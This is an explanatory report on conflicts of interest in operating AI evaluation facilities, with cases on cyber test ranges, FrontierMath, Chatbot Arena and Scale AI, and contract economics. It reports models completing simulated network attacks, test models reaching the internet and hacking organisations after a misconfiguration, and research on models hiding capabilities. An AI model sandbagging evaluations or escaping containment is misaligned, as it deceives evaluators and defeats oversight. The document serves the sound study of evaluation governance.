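# Who should operate a third-party experimental facility when its builder has conflicting incentives

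## The parties to an experimental facility and what each controls

An experimental facility is the equipment, software and staff that people use to run experiments or tests. Familiar examples are wind tunnels, particle accelerators and weapons ranges. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added others, including computing centres shared by many research groups and cyber test ranges, which are isolated networks of simulated computers where testers measure how well an AI model can hack. One organisation may pay for, build and run a facility, or several may divide the work. If several do, whoever commissioned the facility must choose which of them runs it.

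Third-party operation means that a facility is run day to day by an organisation that neither built it nor has products tested there. The usual reason for it is a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that gives a party reason to run the facility, report on it or ration access to it in ways that depart from its purpose. The builder tends to know a new facility best, but builders often have such stakes. Governments have dealt with this problem for decades in laboratories, weapons testing and electricity supply, while in AI it is only a few years old.

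### Who decides what

The sponsor commissions the facility and sets its purpose. It usually pays for the facility, often owns it, and uses its contracts to determine how much every other party may decide. The builder designs and constructs the facility, and its choices limit what the facility can measure. For example, a range made up only of Linux servers cannot show how a model performs on Windows, no matter who operates it. The operator runs the facility from day to day. It controls the settings of each experiment, decides who may use the facility, keeps the records, and is normally the first party able to stop an experiment that goes wrong.

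A user runs its own experiments at the facility, choosing the question and method within limits the operator sets. A developer is a company that makes the AI models under test. It decides which version to hand over, which safeguards to switch off and how long the facility can use the model, and it can end a test by withdrawing it. A developer may also build, operate or use a facility. The overseer, which is independent of the builder and operator, checks how the facility runs and can report or act on what it finds. It takes no part in daily decisions, and it can do little without a right to see the records. Depending on the contract, the sponsor, the operator or the user may control publication, and a developer may have negotiated a say.

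The settings an operator chooses affect the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and found that performance was still rising at that limit. Two older models on the same chart were allowed only 10 million. The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Another operator could have set a lower token limit or used a defended network and published a lower score for the same model.

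The developer also supplies the version of the model, which affects the results. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Different parties can hold these powers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, funding and model access the test depends on. They also divide authority over design, since one party may write the rules (what counts as harm and how to score it) while another only contributes tasks under those rules. They coded who did what in three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes.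 In all three, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but a lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. National income does not explain the pattern by itself, because Canada, a much richer country than Kenya, has no documented run of a model in any of the three exercises. The records also do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

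Adan and colleagues also examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa. Where African teams designed a test but did not control the infrastructure, the researchers rated the teams' independence no higher than "partial". They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. It is still a useful warning to a sponsor who hopes that a good test specification will be enough, because whoever operates the facility decides how the specification works in practice.

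### Owning, operating and being independent

The owner holds legal title to the facility and can sell it, close it or replace the people who run it, but may not know what happens there from day to day. The operator does know, because it holds the passwords and the logs. At many US national laboratories, the government is the owner and an outside contractor is the operator.

A party can also control a resource without owning it. When Adan and colleagues coded their African cases, they asked whether a team controlled its resources for the funded period and whether a provider could withdraw them at will. They rated Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that bought its processors with a foundation grant, as having full authority over its infrastructure. They rated Lelapa AI, a South African organisation that used eight powerful processors through free credits from Microsoft, as having partial authority.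 The same questions apply to a facility's operator. If the builder owns the software licence and can revoke it, a nominally separate operator can run the facility only as long as the builder allows.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, defines third-party evaluation as assessment by an organisation distinct from the model's developer. An evaluator can meet this definition while depending on the developer for most of its income. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, lists three functions for outside assessors: confirming a developer's own tests, probing its safety claims by other methods, and adding expertise or capacity to its in-house team. An assessor in the last role works much like a hired specialist. In the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the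 developer also chooses when to bring assessors in and how deep their assessments go.

Adan and colleagues set a stricter standard. Evaluators must be free to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. They must also have the means to run and repeat tests, and an institution that lasts long enough to keep doing so. The last two conditions concern capacity rather than impartiality, so a sponsor has to check them separately. An operator with no stake in the results can still misconfigure a network, while a firm with a stake may have the best engineers available.

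It is hard to judge from outside whether the operator of a commercial range has a stake in the results. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the security firm SpecterOps advertises "a neutral, independently operated proving ground" with no bias toward any model or vendor. It offers to host and manage ranges for clients, and presents them as a complement to its other security services and its training. The firm may well be neutral, but a sponsor would want to know whether any developer under test also buys those other services, and can't tell from the advertisement.

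### What the facilities contain

An AI evaluation facility combines an environment for the model to act in with tools for monitoring and scoring what it does. The simplest cyber version is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a server and retrieve a hidden string of text, and scoring only requires checking whether it returned the right string. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute was moving beyond these challenges because most consist of a handful of Linux machines that can all see one another, with few false trails and no defenders. AISI's approach to a full range is to run many virtual machines on powerful physical servers, with different operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network and the monitoring software a real company would use. Scoring then requires checking whether the model achieved an effect, such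 as extracting data or disrupting simulated industrial equipment, and staff or automatic graders read the logs to see where it got stuck. Few organisations can build such a range, which Ghanem attributes partly to people with the skills being busy defending real networks.

Outsiders need such a facility because developers otherwise test their own products alone. Developers' teams can see more of their systems than any outside tester, but Hurel and colleagues warn that commercial pressure and the pace of work can leave them with blind spots. Outside testers also need access to the model, which ranges from "black-box" (send a question, read the answer) to "white-box" (inspect the internal parameters and the training data). A tester with a well-equipped range but only black-box access can show that a model broke into a network and still be unsure why.

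A shared compute facility has racks of specialised processors, storage, a fast internal network, and the power and cooling to run them. It also has a queue, software and rules that decide whose job runs next, and staff who help users get their work onto the machines. Outsiders need it because few of them own enough computing power for serious testing, and their access to borrowed computing power runs out. IrokoBench, one of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, combined computing from five short-term sources, each requiring a separate application. None of the five projects that compared models' capabilities documented any computing supply beyond the current project, which they would need to test the next model released. Hardware is not always the obstacle, though. In another of the cases, researchers in Barcelona analysed fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African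 countries on a single consumer-grade processor. The hospitals lacked the specialist staff and the authority to run the evaluation themselves, and a computing centre would not have supplied either.

### Four arrangements in use

The division of roles varies between facilities. AISI says it built The Last Ones, but it also credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges behind its research on multi-step attacks, so sponsor and contractor can both fairly be called the builder. Operation can also be divided. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests that involved another firm's environment. Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards, but a misconfiguration in that environment let them reach the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic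 says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that Anthropic carried out its review with Irregular, a firm that specialises in cyber evaluations. A review in which the developer takes part is useful, but it is not independent oversight.

| Facility | Sponsor or owner | Builder | Operator | Whose experiments | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national laboratory (Oak Ridge) | US Department of Energy | Varies by machine | UT-Battelle, a contractor | Laboratory staff and visiting scientists | Department's inspector general; congressional auditors |
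| Developer's in-house range | The developer | The developer, with or without hired help | The developer's safety or security team | The developer's | None, unless the developer invites one or the law requires it |
| Vendor's range used by a developer (Anthropic, 2026) | Vendor provides the range; Anthropic wants the tests | The vendor | Split: vendor's environment, Anthropic's models and transcripts | Anthropic's | No standing overseer; Anthropic reviewed the incidents with Irregular |
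| Government AI institute (UK AISI) | AISI | AISI and SpecterOps | AISI | AISI's, on developers' models | Parliament and state auditors, for the institute as a whole |

The developer controls almost every decision about its in-house range. AISI sponsors and operates a range that it helped build. It runs the tests itself instead of leaving them to SpecterOps, its outside contractor, so it sets the conditions of its own tests. Oak Ridge comes closest to giving each role to a different party.

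### An invented test range

The following case and its round figures are invented. A sponsor wants to compare the hacking ability of models submitted by three competing developers, A, B and C. It hires a security firm to build a cyber test range for 10 million dollars. Running the range will cost the sponsor 4 million dollars a year, which will add up to the construction cost after two and a half years. The security firm also sells consulting to developer A.

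The firm is the obvious candidate to run the range because its engineers planted every weakness in the network, know each route through it, and could begin testing on the day construction ends. As operator, though, the firm would set the token budget and the number of attempts, decide whose model goes first, judge whether a failed run was the model's fault or the range's, and keep the logs that B and C would need to dispute a score. A new operator with no client among the three would have to learn the system, probably from the firm, and might run it worse for a year or more.

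## Finding the builder's conflicts of interest

Before letting a builder operate a facility, a sponsor can list the builder's stakes: its clients, owners, contracts, reputation and own need for the facility. For each stake, the sponsor asks what the builder would gain, which operating decision could help it do so, and whether anyone else would notice. Some stakes are harmless. For example, a builder that owns shares in a developer can do little for that developer if it only maintains the cooling system. But if it also decides which failed runs to discard, and keeps the only record of them, it can favour the developer without anyone noticing.

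Much of this information has to come from the builder. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed two ties that questions about fees alone would not have revealed: it works from a research centre that also hosts AI companies' staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of those companies.

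The conflicts described below are of six kinds, and one organisation can have several of them.

### A stake in the test result

A developer that builds or operates a test of its own model can choose tasks that suit the model, train it on the answers or pick favourable settings. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues consider this conflict especially serious when governments base regulation on the results. The sponsor also needs to know which result the developer wants. The developer wants a high score on a mathematics test but may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous skills. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which models were prompted or trained to hide particular capabilities.

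The FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how a funder's stake can go unnoticed. The research organisation Epoch AI created the benchmark, and OpenAI paid for it. OpenAI later reported that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this.

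Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. The dispute reached the press in January 2025 (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). An Epoch staff member, commenting under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. In its own statement, Epoch said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, but that it had not done so systematically.

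OpenAI stood to gain publicity from a high score and could have pursued one by training on the solutions. Outsiders could not have detected this from the score alone. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but OpenAI held the evidence that would settle the question.

Epoch responded by preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, Epoch could reasonably suspect that it had learned the other answers. The check is coarse, because for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a gap of up to roughly 13 percentage points between a set of 50 and a set of 250 could easily be due to chance. Epoch also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish both. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists grants with dates and amounts,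 including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

### A stake in showing that its own design works

A builder that operates its own facility also produces much of the evidence on whether the facility works. It may explain away odd results or delay a change that would amount to admitting a mistake. The dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, centered on a design that its operators had built themselves. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators, now a company called LMArena or Arena, use a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn the votes into scores.

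In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Simon Willison, a software developer, noted on his blog that the Llama 4 model that topped the ranking was not the one Meta released to the public.

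A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the highest score can raise its published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is a version's true strength plus some luck, because only a limited number of people vote on it, and the highest score tends to be the luckiest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2. The gain in points therefore depends on how widely the scores vary.

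Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but summarise the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrank towards zero as new votes came in. They also rejected the charge that their policy was unstated, since they had published their rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

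The objection to the simulation is sound, but Singh and colleagues also ran a live experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. LMArena correctly pointed out that this difference was ordinary statistical noise, but a developer free to publish only the higher score would still have gained 17 points by luck, enough to pass the four models that scored in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best version is good, but a developer that submits only one version doesn't get that help.

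LMArena did change its rules. Under its September 2025 policy, every developer may test several versions, and the site marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This removes most of the effect of luck on the score. But developers may still withdraw private versions, and the operators share those versions' results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published.

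### Dependence on repeat business

An operator that hopes for more work from the developers it tests has a reason not to upset them. It might soften a report, leave out a doubtful finding or accept too little time for a proper test. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who need a steady flow of such work may lean towards favourable assessments.

LMArena acquired this conflict after it had become influential, when it began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. LMArena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. These fees cannot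 explain what Singh and colleagues found, because their data end in April 2025, before the service existed.

An operator can depend on a developer even if it takes no money from it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees apart from free use of the companies' products, but it acknowledges that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release but received four. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortage. A less candid evaluator could have kept quiet about it, because a developer that dislikes complaints can invite someone else next time.

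The other business may also come from a different part of the same company. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools. A sponsor that looked only at the evaluation contract would not have found this work, and according to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

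### Access to rivals' secrets

The operator of a shared test facility may see unreleased models, their weaknesses and their planned launch dates. That information is valuable to a competitor. The operator controls who may read the records, and a leak is hard to detect because copying a file leaves the original in place.

This problem can appear after a sponsor has made its choice. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported. The two would design tests together, and developers could decide whether to share their results with the institute. Scale's main business was supplying data for training AI models, and its customers included Google, OpenAI and Meta. So when it was appointed, it depended on repeat business from companies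 whose models it was likely to test.

Four months later, Meta invested 14.3 billion dollars in Scale for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Metz (2025) wrote in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that the deal raised concern that Meta might learn about its rivals' work. Google reportedly planned to leave Scale, as OpenAI was doing. OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks, because it said it had begun reducing its work with Scale before the deal and needed more specialised data.

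Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but they give Meta an interest in Scale's profits and Scale a reason to please its largest investor. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, wrote in an open letter that the company remained independent and as committed as before to protecting customers' data. He also denied that Meta had preferential access, in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Nothing published on the deal shows that he was wrong, but a rival of Meta would have had difficulty checking.

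The government institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had chosen its evaluator before the company's ownership changed. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) still cited the partnership as a model for government testing and did not mention Meta's stake. A sponsor therefore needs to repeat its review whenever the operator changes owners or takes on a major client, and the contract has to require the operator to report such changes.

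### Preference for its own use of scarce capacity

A builder that also wants to use the facility can give its own work the best hours, the newest machines or the first place in the queue. Users who are kept waiting seldom know how long others wait, or whether the operator's explanation is true. This conflict is most serious at shared computing centres.

The scarce resource at Chatbot Arena is visitors' attention. Singh and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI each had a model that took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the highest share for any model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. More battles give a developer more examples of what visitors ask and prefer, which it can use to improve its next model.

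To estimate the value of such data, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how models would score on the live site. It also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

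LMArena had no models of its own to favour, but the case shows how much an operator can influence through a sampling rule that few users examine. A builder with its own models in the ranking could write the same rule and give the same explanation.

### A motive to hide faults and incidents

The operator usually learns of a fault first. If it also built the facility, the fault may mean a repair bill, a penalty or a lost contract. The operator can record the fault as a user's mistake, delay reporting it or leave it out of the log. If nobody else has a copy of the log, others are unlikely to discover the omission.

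An operator's public record can be very incomplete. Singh and colleagues found that the Chatbot Arena operators' code listed 47 of 243 public models as retired, while 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles without notice to their developers. The gap doesn't prove that the operators meant to conceal anything, since there were ordinary reasons to retire a model, such as the end of its developer's support. But outsiders had to reconstruct the true number from battle records and old copies of the leaderboard. LMArena now keeps a public list of retired models.

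An operator has more to lose by reporting a containment failure, in which a model under test gets out of its isolated network. Anthropic published its account of the misconfigured tests in which its models reached the internet, but a sponsor cannot count on every operator to report failures that are its own fault.

### Conflict, bias and error

A conflict of interest exists before anyone runs a test, and a sponsor can identify it from contracts, client lists and share registers. Results are biased if they tend to depart from the truth in one direction. Finding bias requires comparing results, for example by having a second operator repeat the tests or by checking whether one developer's runs are discarded more often than another's. An error is a mistake or accident that favours someone only by chance, if at all.

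None of these proves either of the others. OpenAI had a conflict over FrontierMath, but there is no public proof that a score was biased. On Chatbot Arena, publishing only the best score pushes results upwards, whatever the operators intended. The 17-point gap between two identical models was due to chance. An operator with no conflict can also introduce bias by accident, for instance by building a range that suits one developer's software.

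Some disputes come from different definitions. LMArena complained that Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when its own figure was 40.9%. The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models, because Singh and colleagues count "open-weight" models separately. Anyone can download an open-weight model's internal parameters, but its training data and code may be secret. Singh and colleagues' estimates for the two groups, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

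Critics can have conflicts of interest too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* has several co-authors at Cohere, a developer whose models LMArena ranks. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its competitors, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending a product it had built. Both sides had something to gain, so the live experiment and the voting records are better evidence than either side's account of its motives.

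### What conflicted parties contribute

Excluding everyone with a stake would often leave a facility without the people or money it needs. Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. NPR reports that the field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with AI companies during their careers.

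Developers also control access to their models. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, note that an outside auditor may lack critical data. Thurnherr and colleagues add that developing some tests requires repeated work on the specific model, so the people who write a test may need as much access as those who run it. When a danger is near and no good test exists, they would assign the work to whoever can develop one fastest.

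In its announcement, Scale AI made a similar argument for its role, saying that without outside testers the government would have to build costly facilities that would probably not meet demand. But NIST, the government standards agency that houses CAISI, says the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI depends on agreements with developers for this work, so it still needs their cooperation even though it has its own testers.

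A party with a conflict of interest can often contribute without controlling the decision that the conflict affects. Thurnherr and colleagues think it reasonable for AI companies to bear much of the cost of evaluations, since they gain most from advanced models, but see a risk in having the companies carry them out. OpenAI could have paid for FrontierMath without seeing any solutions. A builder can likewise explain its range to an operator without choosing which runs count. However, separating roles in this way may exclude the people who understand a decision best from making it.

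### The conflicts at the invented test range

The security firm that built the invented range sells consulting to developer A, a competitor of B and C. The sponsor's list might look like this:

| Kind of conflict | What the firm could gain | Decision that could serve the gain | Would the sponsor, B or C notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Nothing directly, since it makes no models | None | Does not arise unless the firm invests in a developer |
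| Its own design | Reputation and orders for more ranges | Blame a model when the range is at fault | Only if another engineer repeats the run |
| Repeat business | More consulting work from A | Discard runs that A would dislike | Only with a full log of discarded runs |
| Rivals' secrets | Knowledge of B's and C's models that helps it advise A | Let its consultants read test records | Almost certainly not |
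| Scarce capacity | Free use of the range for training and sales | Book its own sessions ahead of tests | They would see delays but not the cause |
| Hidden faults | No repair bill or penalty | Leave a fault out of the log | Rarely, while the firm holds the only log |

The firm could change the measured success rate by choosing which runs to discard. Suppose A's model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, and the firm dismisses half of the 70 failures as faults in the range. The success rate rises to 30 in 65, or 46%. If A wanted its model to look less dangerous, the firm could instead discard half of the successes and report 15 in 85, or 18%. Either way, B and C would see only the final percentage.

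A new range will have real faults, so the sponsor should expect some discarded runs. It would learn more by comparing how many runs the firm discarded for each developer. If the firm discarded 35 of A's runs but only 5 each from B and C, it should explain the difference to the sponsor. The cause might be innocent, such as a server that failed on the day of A's tests, and the sponsor should be able to check that in the log.

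The sponsor would also have to keep the list up to date. If B bought a minority stake in the firm during the second year, the firm would have reasons to favour two of the three competitors. C would then have the most to fear from the operator, which had seemed much safer to C when the range opened.

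## Deciding whether the builder should also operate

A sponsor that finds a serious conflict of interest can bar the builder from running the facility, but it may then get a worse facility. A firm that expects to run what it builds has a reason to build it well, because its mistakes will cost it money later. Economists have studied this choice mainly for roads, prisons, schools and hospitals. Under traditional procurement, a government pays one firm to build the facility and later hires another to run it. In a public–private partnership, one firm or group of firms does both under a single contract that often lasts for decades, an arrangement economists call bundling.

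### Hart's model

In *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, Hart (2003) notes that a building is hard to describe completely in a contract, so the builder can meet every written requirement and still vary the result. Hart considers two kinds of investment in such variations. A useful investment, i, makes the facility both better and cheaper to run, as a well-designed, airy prison might be. A corner-cutting investment, e, also makes it cheaper to run but lowers its quality. Hart's example is an electric fence, which lets a prison employ fewer guards but may not be what the government had in mind.

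The benefit to society, B, and the running cost, C, are:

B = B₀ + β(i) − b(e)

C = C₀ − γ(i) − c(e)

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and running cost of the most basic facility the contract allows. The useful investment adds β(i) to the benefit and takes γ(i) off the running cost. Corner-cutting takes c(e) off the running cost but does harm worth b(e). The builder spends i on the useful investment and e on corner-cutting, so the sponsor wants the builder to maximize B − C − i − e. Hart assumes that corner-cutting does more harm than good, so the ideal e is zero.

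Under separate contracts, the builder receives a fixed price, P₀, and keeps P₀ − i − e, so it earns most by spending nothing on either investment. It therefore cuts no corners, which is the right amount, but it also makes no useful investment, because it gains nothing from lower running costs. If operators compete for the later contract, the government gets those savings by paying the winner a lower price.

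Under a bundled contract, the builder receives a fixed price, P, for building and running the facility, and keeps P − C − i − e. Because it now gains from lower running costs, it keeps investing until one more dollar spent on i or e would save exactly one dollar, which means γ′(i) = 1 and c′(e) = 1. It still ignores the extra benefit, β(i), and the harm, b(e), because both fall on the public. It therefore spends too little on i, the useful investment, and too much on e, the corner-cutting one.

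The result is the same if the builder hires another company to run the facility, because the builder still pays that company's costs. A sponsor that wants separation therefore has to hire the operator directly.

### A numerical example

The numbers in this example are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. Suppose the useful investment adds 4√i to the benefit and saves 2√i in running costs. Corner-cutting saves 2√e and does harm worth k√e, where k measures how harmful it is. Because of the square roots, each additional dollar achieves less than the one before.

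The full value of the useful investment is 6√i − i, which is largest at i = 9, where it equals 18 − 9 = 9. The full value of corner-cutting is (2 − k)√e − e. If k is at least 2, this is negative for any e above 0, so the ideal is e = 0.

A builder that also operates the facility considers only its own savings, so it chooses i to maximise 2√i − i and e to maximise 2√e − e. It therefore spends 1 on each. The useful investment then yields 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, and the corner-cutting yields 2 − k − 1 = 1 − k.

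| Arrangement | i | e | Net gain over the basic facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bundled contract | 1 | 1 | 6 − k |
| Ideal, if k is at least 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Bundling beats separation only if k is below 6. At k = 3 it gains 3, a third of the ideal. At k = 8 it loses 2, so the sponsor would do better with the most basic facility and a separate operator. Hart assumes that the harm grows faster as corner-cutting increases, whereas here it grows more slowly. This difference doesn't affect the builder's choices because the builder ignores the harm.

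### What the sponsor can put in a contract

The comparison changes if the sponsor can describe a good building precisely enough to require i = 9. A separate builder must then deliver it, and the gain is 9. Under a bundled contract with the same requirement, the builder would also cut corners, and the gain would be 9 + 1 − k, or 10 − k, so bundling is worse for any k above 1.

Now suppose the sponsor cannot describe a good building but can measure the service well enough to prevent corner-cutting. A separate builder still invests nothing, so the gain is 0. A builder that also operates still makes the useful investment because it wants to save money, so the gain is 5.

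Hart's rule, which follows from these two cases, is that the sponsor should bundle if it can specify and measure the service but not the building, and separate if it can specify the building but not the service. He tentatively suggested that separation suits prisons and schools, and that bundling may suit hospitals because a hospital is a complex building and performance measures can capture some of how it treats patients.

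Others classify hospitals differently. *The Impact of Public-Private Partnerships (PPPs) in Infrastructure, Health and Education* (Fabre and Straub, 2021), a review of partnerships around the world, rates how well contracts can cover the service and the physical asset in each sector. For health, it rates the service "mediocre" and the asset "good", which under Hart's rule would favour separation. The disagreement is about hospitals rather than the rule, but it shows that a sponsor needs advice from people who know the particular kind of facility.

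Supporters of bundling often see an advantage in letting the sponsor describe the service it wants and leave the details of the building to the builder. Hart warns that this also gives the builder more room to skimp on the useful investment. A sponsor that bundles should still specify whatever it can about the building.

### When better design raises running costs

In Hart's model, a better building is always cheaper to run. Other economists have asked what happens if a better building costs more to run. They call the effect of design on running costs an externality, which is positive if better design lowers those costs and negative if it raises them.

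*Build It or Not* (Martimort and Pouyet, 2006) assumes that the sponsor can measure quality and running costs only roughly. If the sponsor pays a bonus for measured quality, the builder's income therefore depends partly on luck. Firms want extra payment for bearing that risk, so the sponsor keeps the bonus modest, and a builder that doesn't also operate the facility makes less effort than would be ideal.

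A builder that also operates the facility bears some of its running costs, which can strengthen or weaken its incentive to work on quality. In the model, its effort on quality is a − αδ, where a is the bonus per unit of quality, α is the share of running costs that the firm bears, and δ is the change in running costs per unit of effort. Suppose the firm bears 60% of running costs. If a unit of effort lowers those costs by 0.5, the firm makes 0.3 units more effort than it would for the bonus alone. If a unit raises them by 0.5, the firm makes 0.3 units less, and the sponsor would have to make up for it with a larger bonus, which carries more risk. Martimort and Pouyet conclude that the sponsor should bundle building and operation in one contract if effort on quality lowers running costs (a positive externality), and separate them if it raises those costs.

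*Building and managing facilities for public services* (Bennett and Iossa, 2006) considers innovations that nobody can describe in advance. *The Simple Micro-Economics of Public-Private Partnerships* (Iossa and Martimort, 2008) summarises the result: a positive externality between building and operation favours bundling them, while a negative one can favour separating them. Ownership also matters in Bennett and Iossa's model, because the owner decides whether to adopt an innovation. Private ownership suits a general-purpose building that will keep a high market value, such as an office. A cyber test range designed around one sponsor's questions would have few other buyers, so the case for letting the builder own it is weaker.

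Iossa and Martimort add that when higher quality raises running costs (a negative externality), separating building from operation helps only if the builder has some reason to invest in quality that the prospect of those costs would weaken. This is because a builder that gets a fixed price and no reward of any kind for quality does the minimum whether or not it will operate the facility.

A cyber test range has externalities of both kinds. Software that restores the network after each run saves staff time and makes the runs easier to compare. Live defenders, varied operating systems and detailed logs make the test more realistic, but someone has to maintain the systems and read the logs. A builder that will run the range for a fixed price would gladly supply the restoration software but might leave out the defenders.

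Something similar happened in British schools. Iossa and Martimort cite an Audit Commission report which found that many early schools built under the Private Finance Initiative, the UK's partnership programme, had few windows, poor acoustics and poor air. Windows let in daylight, but the operator has to pay when vandals break them. Local authorities began writing more detailed specifications, and the buildings improved. The sponsor of a range can likewise require live defenders in writing, but this works only for features it knows to ask for.

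A builder may also avoid useful work to protect its later income. *How (Not) to Foster Innovations in Public Infrastructure Projects* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018) cites research on hospitals whose builders also operated them and had a reason not to make the buildings easy to adapt, because they could charge for alterations later. In the paper's own model, having one firm build and operate a facility encourages innovations during construction that make later innovation more valuable, but can discourage those that make it less valuable.

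Dependence on the builder is a serious concern for AI test ranges, which need frequent changes as models improve. A builder-operator that charges for each new attack route would profit from a range that only its own engineers could modify. The sponsor can reduce this risk by agreeing on prices for common changes before construction, or by requiring a design that other engineers can extend.

### How bundled contracts have performed

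Bundled projects have often finished on time and saved money. Iossa and Martimort report Treasury figures from 2003 in which 76% of British partnership projects finished on time, compared with 30% of traditional ones. A report commissioned by a Treasury taskforce estimated savings of 17%, but critics calculated that the average fell to 6% without a few outliers. In prisons, where staff account for 80% of running costs, auditors found that new designs reduced overall costs by about 30%, largely because the prisons needed fewer staff.

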